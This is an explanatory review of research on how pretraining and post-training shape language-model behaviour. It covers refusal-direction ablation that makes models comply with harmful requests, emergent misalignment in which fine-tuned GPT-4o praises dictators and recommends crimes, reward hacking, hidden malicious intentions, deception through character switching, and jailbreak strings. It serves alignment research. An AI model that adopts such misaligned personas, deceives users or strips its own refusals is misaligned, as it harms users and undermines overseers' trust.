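The assumption behind this is doubtful for actual assistants, because developers train on the two sets of data one after the other and do not minimise the combined total. An argument based only on amounts also does not explain why reversing the order of two equal amounts of text changed the later loss of refusals by about 15 points. Fine-tuning can also badly disrupt pretrained abilities. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned their checkpoints on classification, performance on writing tasks fell by an average of 61.4 per cent, though this may be partly because the models learned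 to give very short answers.

Fine-tuning a model towards the opposite behaviour also makes it hard to tell whether the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new data. The maths training in *Safety Pretraining* avoids this problem because it rewarded neither refusal nor compliance. Refusals still declined, but much less in the models with safer pretraining, as you would expect if pretrained tendencies partly re-emerge, whether or not the compression argument explains why.

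### Which traits pretraining appears to fix

Of the traits tested, cognitive biases are the most clearly tied to the base model. Political opinions are much less tied to it, since Bhatia and colleagues changed them with both SFT and DPO. Refusals are in between, because post-training can install them in almost any model but pretraining affects how well they last. A preference between "Freedom" and "Love" also starts in the base model, but training on enough comparisons can remove it from some reward models.

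This list is short, and every experiment described here that changed the pretraining data and then tested an assistant used small models, with fewer than 7 billion parameters. None of them measured how pretraining affects calibration, invented citations or the variety of a finished assistant's answers. *Alignment Pretraining* included no reinforcement learning, and the arithmetic training in *Similar Models Learn Differently* was brief and narrow compared with what large developers now do. It is unknown whether the effects of pretraining text would survive months of reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

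## What changes inside the network?

Two checkpoints can give different answers even though their internal representations are nearly the same. To find out what a training stage changed, researchers compare the checkpoints' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. In the open models they have compared most closely, which have 12 billion parameters or fewer, post-training mostly preserves how the network represents facts and truth. It changes the representation of refusal more, and it can strongly affect whether an answer reflects information the network already represents.

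### Finding a direction and testing it elsewhere

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one outputs a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, which can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To find a direction for some property, researchers run the model on texts with the property and texts without it, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

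v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token. The true and false statements should otherwise be as similar as possible, because if all the true ones were about cities and all the false ones about animals, v would mostly separate cities from animals.

The network may not use this difference, so researchers next add it to the activation while the model generates text, h ← h + λv, and check whether the property becomes stronger in the output. They can also remove a direction with h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

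Finally, researchers try the direction at another checkpoint. This can work because the later checkpoint started with the earlier one's weights, so its dimensions keep their meaning unless training changes it. Adding the direction to the other checkpoint is a stronger test than comparing two directions by cosine similarity, which is quick but can mislead. Activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so unrelated directions can look alike. In one of Laubrock's comparisons, a cosine had to exceed 0.43 to beat 95 per cent of random directions.

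### Knowledge and truthfulness

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models on knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each base model with its developer's Instruct version and with an SFT model that another group had trained from the same base. The Llama SFT model comes from Tülu 3, so it is a separate branch and not a step towards Meta's Instruct model.

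To locate knowledge, researchers swapped activations between runs, a technique called activation patching. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one token and layer with the one from "The city of Paris is in France". If the model then leaned towards "TRUE", that location carried relevant information. Repeating the swap at every token and layer produced a map for each model. The maps for the Llama base model and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Part of this agreement comes from setting weak effects to zero before the comparison, and single locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

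Du and colleagues also swapped activations between checkpoints. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has developed new ones that the base model cannot use.

The truthfulness direction transferred well in Llama. A classifier built from the base model's activations judged statements from the Instruct model's activations with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the subject. This was always within four points of a classifier built from the Instruct model itself. To measure steering on false statements, the researchers calculated

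(D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If steering raises D from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 0.8, or 80 per cent of the largest possible change. With a matching measure for true statements, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.88.

These were short, unambiguous statements that the model only had to label. A model can keep this direction intact and still abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

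### Refusal

To find a direction for refusal, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They removed this direction to reduce refusals of harmful requests and added it to cause refusals of harmless ones. The table shows how often Llama's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

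| Requests and change to the model | Base | SFT (Tülu 3) | Instruct (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, SFT model's direction removed | not tested | as above | 36% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | as above | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
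| Harmless, SFT model's direction added | not tested | as above | 98% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | as above | 85% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on Meta's Instruct model and had very low cosine similarity with the post-trained models' directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction. In one clear exception, the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests.

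The base direction may also not be a refusal direction. The base model refused only about a fifth of the harmful requests, and removing the direction barely changed that. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests could therefore mostly reflect their subject matter. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which would explain why a direction for one is a poor substitute for the other.

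Refusal directions transfer better from a chat model to its base model than the other way round. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that a refusal direction from a chat model also works in its base model. The base model can apparently turn activation along this direction into a refusal, even though harmful requests seldom produce that activation. The SFT model's direction also worked well in Meta's model, although different developers trained the two. Perhaps their shared base model makes some internal ways of producing refusals easier to learn than others.

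### Confidence

Post-trained models are often more confident than their accuracy justifies. One possible cause is a change in entropy neurons. These last-layer neurons barely affect which token is most likely, but they make the whole distribution sharper or flatter, much as temperature does. Du and colleagues looked for them by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and choosing the ten whose effect was most even across the vocabulary.

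The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so post-training probably does not create a new set of them. Du and colleagues also conclude that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, but their evidence is too weak to show this. The same neuron can be more active in one model than in another, and they did not switch any neurons off to measure their effect. The cause of the overconfidence remains unknown.

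### Directions for character traits

A direction can also represent a trait such as cruelty or flattery, and is then called a persona vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous persona vectors at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

The usual method tells a chat model to behave in a certain way, but base models do not reliably follow instructions. The researchers instead described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm…") and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A second prompt described the opposite character. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only those that passed on both counts went into the averages. To make steering comparable between checkpoints, they used

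h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of the activations in the model they were steering. At c = 0.5, for example, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

The method first worked within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Usable directions may exist earlier, but the method needs coherent text, which the model could not yet write. The effect of the direction for the evil trait levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas the direction for the humorous trait still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

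Directions from early checkpoints still worked in the finished Instruct model, although those from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect. The directions changed considerably during pretraining. At the first usable checkpoint, a direction's cosine similarity with its final version was only about 0.3. The evil continuations changed too, with cruelty for pleasure becoming more common.

In a base model, adding the evil direction raised the average evil score from 1–2 to about 9–23 out of 100, depending on the prompt style. Responses varied widely, so many probably changed little while a few changed a lot.

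Only the impolite direction had less effect after SFT. The effects of the evil and sycophantic directions fell at DPO, and RLVR reduced them only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this as suppression of the traits at DPO, but they measured how far an added vector changes the output, not how often the trait appears without it. The difference matters for sycophancy. After DPO, the OLMo 3 Instruct line was harder to push towards flattery with a vector, but Blank and colleagues found that the same line changed its answers in response to bare objections much more often.

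When the researchers repeated the work on Apertus 8B, the directions already worked at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. Apertus Instruct showed less suppression overall, but directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. The directions therefore seem to form early in both models, while how post-training affects them depends on the recipe.

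Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on such traits, but their experiments cover only four traits and do not test this claim. A direction that steers a model may also not be one the model ordinarily uses. Laubrock notes that adding a vector can change the output through a different internal pathway from the one researchers intended.

### The Assistant Axis

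In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play hundreds of characters, and found a direction in each model's activations for each character. These directions varied most in how closely the character resembled the models' usual Assistant. Moving a model's activations towards the Assistant end made it more helpful and harmless. Moving them the other way made it more willing to claim to be someone else, and large shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

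The axis also exists in base models, where it favours helpful human roles, such as consultants and coaches, over spiritual ones. In the chat models, activations drifted away from the Assistant end during some conversations, especially those about the model's own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users. Keeping activations within a set range along the axis reduced the resulting misbehaviour. Post-training therefore seems to make the Assistant the default persona without ensuring that the model keeps it for a whole conversation.

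### The overall shape of the representations

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Melody Li and colleagues measured how widely a model's activations spread, without looking for any particular trait. They calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the activations use. It would be 100 if the activations varied equally along 100 dimensions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lay along one.

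In OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the effective rank first fell sharply during pretraining, then rose as the models memorised many short word sequences, and then fell again as their scores on other tasks improved. SFT and DPO raised the effective rank, while RLVR lowered it and made the output less varied.

Effective rank does not measure how varied the answers are. SFT raised the effective rank here, but it removed more variety than any other stage in several of the model families described earlier. Li and colleagues' results link the shape of the activations to changes in behaviour, but they do not show that one causes the other.

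### Features that carry over and features that are new

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or an apology. In another 2024 study, Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version. Most base features therefore still describe the chat model well. However, a good overall reconstruction can miss a small new feature that has a large effect on behaviour.

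To find new features, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns one set of features from both the base model and the chat model and shows which ones appear in only one. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others showed that early crosscoders overstated the difference, because the training method could label a feature as unique to the chat model when both models had it. After correcting for this in Gemma 2 2B, they still found features specific to the chat model, including several for different kinds of refusal and others for false information and personal questions.

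Much of what chat training adds appears at the special tokens that mark conversation turns, according to work that Laubrock reviews. Some behaviours that seem new in a finished model originate earlier in training. For example, Heidari and colleagues (2026) found that one base model already represented whether it was being tested, and that SFT strengthened this representation.

### Why narrowly trained test models can mislead

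Researchers often test such methods on models they have fine-tuned to have one unusual property. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that these models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. They examined 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and one had learned to express a love of cats.

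The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, when the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cakes.

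They then had GPT-5 work out what each model had been trained to do. It identified the broad aim for 91 per cent of them when it had the activation differences and up to five questions to the models, but for only 39 per cent without the differences, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the network can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues cancelled the constant difference, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, but two of three models got better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning. However, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed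 in.

Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, presumably because its examples cover so many subjects. A method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail to find what ordinary post-training changed. For the same reason, estimates based on narrow fine-tuning may not reflect how large or simple the changes from chat training are.

### What a model represents and what it answers

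Post-training can also leave information in place while changing how the model uses it to answer. Laubrock tested this by asking six base models and their post-trained versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. He compared the models' answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' activations. If a probe can identify the author but the model's answer does not, the network represents the information but does not use it to answer.

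To score both, he used

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and z converts that chance into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A score of 1 means that the AI text ranks higher 76 per cent of the time, and a negative score means that the ranking is reversed.

The probes did well on all three kinds of text, with typical scores of 1.35 to 3.70, although a classifier using only word counts did about as well or better. The models' own answers were often near chance or reversed. Post-training made these answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2, the score on textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and then hardly changed. These scores come from the probabilities of the two answers, but many of the models gave the same answer for nearly every text.

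Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", showed the opposite effect. The highest possible score on this test was 4.54.

| Base model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

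The activations of the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models already separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the models' answers did not. SFT largely or fully corrected the answers. The SFT data may explain why the models improved on negation but not on authorship. A search of this data for both models found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

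Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of who had written a news article. One version had correct labels and another had random ones.

| Test texts | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
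| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The model learned from the correct labels to use signs of AI authorship that work for news but indicate the opposite in the chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves barely changed. A small amount of training can therefore change how a model uses the information it represents, which can make its answers better or worse. The experiment does not explain the decline in the official OLMo 2 model, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

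Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to background information. If the share of AI-written texts given in the prompt is 80 per cent instead of 20, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 6 to 51 per cent of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of this overreaction depended on the wording and partly reflects the more extreme probabilities that post-trained models give in general.

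### Are these changes shallow?

Laubrock's results contradict the idea that post-training is "shallow" in the sense of changing only the layers nearest the output. He built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, then tested them on the textbook summaries. The Apertus base model scored 0.43 and its SFT version scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, while the reverse combination scored −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the effect of SFT. However, both hybrids scored outside the range of the original models, so the results do not show exactly where the network computes the difference.

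Swapping activations showed that, from about the middle of the network onwards, the checkpoints differed at the tokens after the text, where the model computes its answer. In earlier layers, SFT sometimes changed the representation of the text itself. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's layer 12 activations for a negated statement into the base model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. In Apertus, this transferred at most 23 per cent.

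"Shallow" is a more accurate description if it means that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The truthfulness direction, most features and several trait directions carry over from the base model. The new representations of facts and the features specific to chat models are exceptions, and the evidence on whether refusal carries over is mixed.

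Training can change behaviour a lot even when it reuses old representations. Apertus went from ranking negated statements the wrong way round to ranking them perfectly, while the probe's score stayed the same. "Shallow" is therefore a poor general description of these changes, especially for long reinforcement learning, whose internal effects these experiments barely cover.

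## Does post-training select an existing character or build a new one?

Post-training reuses much of what a base model already represents, including directions for character traits. One explanation is that the base model could already write the Assistant as a character, and that post-training makes this character the default and settles its details. This would account for why training on one narrow kind of bad response can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers disagree about how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold after much longer reinforcement learning.

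### From simulators to the persona selection model

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", janus argued that it is a mistake to ask what a model like GPT-3 wants. A model trained to predict text can continue text from a saint or a swindler, so janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to things governed by those laws.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chat assistants in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). In one of their examples, an assistant playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, but the model has not chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. They concluded that a model keeps many possible characters open, and that the conversation narrows them down.

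In "the void" (2025), nostalgebraist pointed out that when Askell and colleagues wrote their fourteen conversations with an AI assistant in 2021, no such assistant existed, so the pretraining text could not show how one behaves or what it cares about. nostalgebraist argued that this left the character undefined, and that science fiction and text about earlier chatbots have since filled it in. On this view, post-training could not simply select the Assistant, because the pretraining text did not contain a finished version of the character.

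Marks and colleagues combined these ideas into the persona selection model, and do not claim that the ideas are new. They hold that a model learns in pretraining to write many characters, or personas, based on real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then changes how likely different versions of the Assistant character are, and refines them. In their view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the resulting model behaves.

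Marks and colleagues' model allows for new skills. For example, nobody in the pretraining text used Anthropic's format for calling tools, but post-training can teach the network that the Assistant knows it. The model also doesn't require a single, consistent Assistant. Post-training leaves a range of them, and the conversation can shift which one appears. Marks and colleagues accept that the network sometimes stops simulating the character or simulates it badly, and they leave open whether the character explains all of the product's behaviour.

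### Training examples as evidence about the Assistant

The central idea is that each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For a prompt x, a response y and a possible character c, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x, y) = p(c) · p(y | x, c) / Z

where p(c) is the probability of the character before training, p(y | x, c) is the chance that such a character would give this response, and Z makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for ordinary code and the training response contains a security flaw. All the figures here are invented.

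| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing insecure code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and ethical | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 0.18 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 | about 0.49 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | about 0.33 |

Carelessness becomes the most likely explanation, but the probability of malice rises by a larger factor, about sixteen. This also affects answers on other subjects. Suppose the three characters would give a harmful answer to a question unrelated to the training example 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a harmful answer to that question then rises from about 1.3 to 17 per cent.

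Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, and all three characters would comply equally often. The likelihoods cancel, so the code provides no evidence about the Assistant's character and the probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

The reweighting formula for RLHF has the same form but applies to one prompt at a time. Under the persona selection model, a change on one prompt can spread to others because the same character answers them all. Marks and colleagues think it would be too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

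### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, as we would expect from the worked example.

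The rate of misaligned answers in that study was only 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). If every training example counted as independent evidence, the rates should be much higher. With the invented figures above, a second example would raise the probability of malice to 0.64, and ten would raise it above 0.999. Training must therefore give repeated examples much less weight, or the malicious character must answer most questions normally. Either way, the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

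*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the cause is not simply that fine-tuning undid safety training.

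Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that favoured inaccurate responses, and the model became broadly misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written demonstration. The researchers suggest that such a simple signal could have this effect because the model already represented something like a misaligned character.

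Other cases of wide generalisation involve no misconduct. Marks and colleagues describe a later study by Betley's group in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38.

### Features for villains and for helpful assistants

To find out what the bad advice had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, built from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features that became most active after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten affected misalignment especially strongly. Adding the strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining documents, this feature responds to quotations from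 morally questionable characters.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened in the misaligned models. The one that weakened most responds to explanatory web text and, in chats, is especially active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced the misalignment score to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when the researchers weakened them in the original model, so losing some of the Assistant's usual manner is apparently not enough to make a model misaligned.

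These results fit the selection account well, as do the early trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found and the presence of the Assistant Axis in base models. The autoencoder results show that fine-tuning changes the strength of existing features. Fine-tuning may also create new ones, which an autoencoder built on pretraining text is poorly suited to finding.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features in four open models to a million web documents. The best matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and responses derived from the same content did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only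 when the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The persona selection model can explain the difference. A villainous response in the Assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a story about a villain shows only that villains exist. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for good conduct, in which values introduced in pretraining showed up in behaviour mostly after post-training. However, the synthetic examples also differed from the web documents in style and format, which may explain some of the effect.

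### Inference or side effect

Emergent misalignment could also be a side effect of optimisation. The weights that help a model write insecure code may also affect its answers on other subjects, without any inference about character. Nadaf, who calls this the accumulation account, tested it against the inference account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. These differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, far more than expected by chance. Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice.

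| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the shared directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

This supports the inference account, because the link between subjects existed before the fine-tuning and the effect depended on it. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. It may have left the model unable to portray a reckless adviser, in which case there was no misconduct to spread to other subjects. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it cannot show that the directions came from pretraining.

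One result went against the inference account, which predicts that framing the insecure code as educational should lower the rate of misaligned answers. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on each version, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational one. The first training step did push slightly harder towards misaligned answers with the insecure version, but this difference never appeared in what the model wrote.

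### Changing what a response implies

If the implication of a response matters more than its content, a developer should be able to change the implication and keep the content. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on prompts that included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then testing it without that instruction.

The simplest case used school maths problems with answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

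The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment when "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to the training prompts. It worked for datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and odd preferences in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on the odd preferences without the instruction also caused some misalignment, though few people would have called them evidence of malice.

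The content of the instruction mattered. A prompt that described hidden errors in code worked, but a similar one that did not mention errors had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

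Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training responses less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the loss on a Spanish response is small, so the weights change little. This explanation may not require a character at all. It predicts much the same result as the inference about character, so inoculation alone is weak evidence for choosing between them.

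An inoculated model could still produce broadly misaligned answers when the researchers gave it the prompt "You write insecure code" at test time. They call this mysterious. One possible explanation is that training had linked insecure code to the malicious character in the instruction, so mentioning the code brought the character back.

Permission to cheat had a similar effect in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment on reward hacking, so context also matters beyond short fine-tuning runs with written responses.

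A model can also learn how the Assistant behaves without seeing examples of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. The persona selection model predicts this result, because both descriptions of a character and examples of its behaviour are evidence about what it is like.

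### A prediction tested on base models

Most of this evidence predates the term "persona selection model". *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested a less obvious consequence of the model. If post-trained models draw on characters from pretraining, a base model should recognise traces of those characters in their output.

Amram gave OLMo 3 7B Instruct a hidden instruction, such as a secret desire to harm the user combined with an order to act helpfully. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, and filters removed anything suspicious. The OLMo 3 base model then scored each answer twice, once after a paragraph describing an assistant with the secret desire and once after a neutral description. The total over k answers is

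Λ = Σᵢ [ log P(xᵢ | A, qᵢ) − log P(xᵢ | B, qᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is an answer, qᵢ its question, and A and B are the two descriptions. A high total suggests that description A fits the source better.

The table gives the chance that each method ranked a set of 30 responses from the first source above a set from the second. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Sources compared | Base model | OLMo 3 Instruct, asked directly | GPT-4.1, asked directly |
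|---|---|---|---|
| Secret wish to harm or no instruction, text | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Secret wish to harm or to befriend, text | 0.88 | not above 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Love of owls or of trains, number sequences | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or of eagles, number sequences | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The Qwen2.5 base model could also pick up the signals in OLMo's answers, so the signals do not depend entirely on shared weights. But the secret wishes left no detectable trace in number sequences, where the base model scored 0.52.

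The result shows that describing a character affects the output of base and post-trained models in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about the effects of post-training, because the hidden trait came from a prompt. The descriptions also closely resembled the hidden instructions, and similar words may shift the probabilities of later words in similar ways. Rewording the descriptions weakened the signal in some cases but did not remove it, so similar wording is probably not the whole explanation.

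### Behaviour that does not look like a character's

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem to count against their account. Models that are good at mathematics have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered that the equation was incorrect, then that it was correct, in the same response. Some nearly nonsensical strings make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse, although it is hard to see why such a string would change anyone's view of the Assistant.

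Marks and colleagues compare these cases to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have intended the mistake or may not know the real boiling point. The sentence stops being an attempt to write the character only if it has some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. They think the models' mistakes mostly come from limited ability or faults in the network, which distort its portrayal of the Assistant.

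This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but without an independent way to identify such faults, people could use it to explain away almost any behaviour that does not fit. The features that appear only after post-training raise a similar problem. Marks and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether these features extend the Assistant character or are something separate.

Even in the cases it covers, the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the character produced by fine-tuning will be, or whether that character fully explains the language model's behaviour (*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, 2026).

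### Aims behind the character

A more serious rival view is that the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. Its supporters often picture an alien creature, a "shoggoth", wearing a friendly mask. If this view is right, a developer could give the Assistant excellent values and still have an unsafe system, because the network would decide when to follow them. At the other extreme is the view that the network resembles an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no aims at all.

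The two views differ most clearly on how a model behaves when it has no Assistant to play. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the line as part of a computer file. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models usually continue such text much as base models do. This is evidence against a strong version of the first view, because a network with settled aims might be expected to pursue them there too.

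They also found an exception. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the outcome that chose the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. It showed the same tendency across 50 variants, while its base model gave both outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the training may have spread the Assistant's traits to other characters. This experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

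In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might choose which character the network uses. Suppose a network can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user although neither character is lying, so checking whether each character is honest would miss the problem.

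### What long reinforcement learning might build

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour when there is no existing character to select. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, with no human games to imitate. Critics of the selection account can argue that enough reinforcement learning on agent tasks would likewise give a language model dispositions that no character in the pretraining text had.

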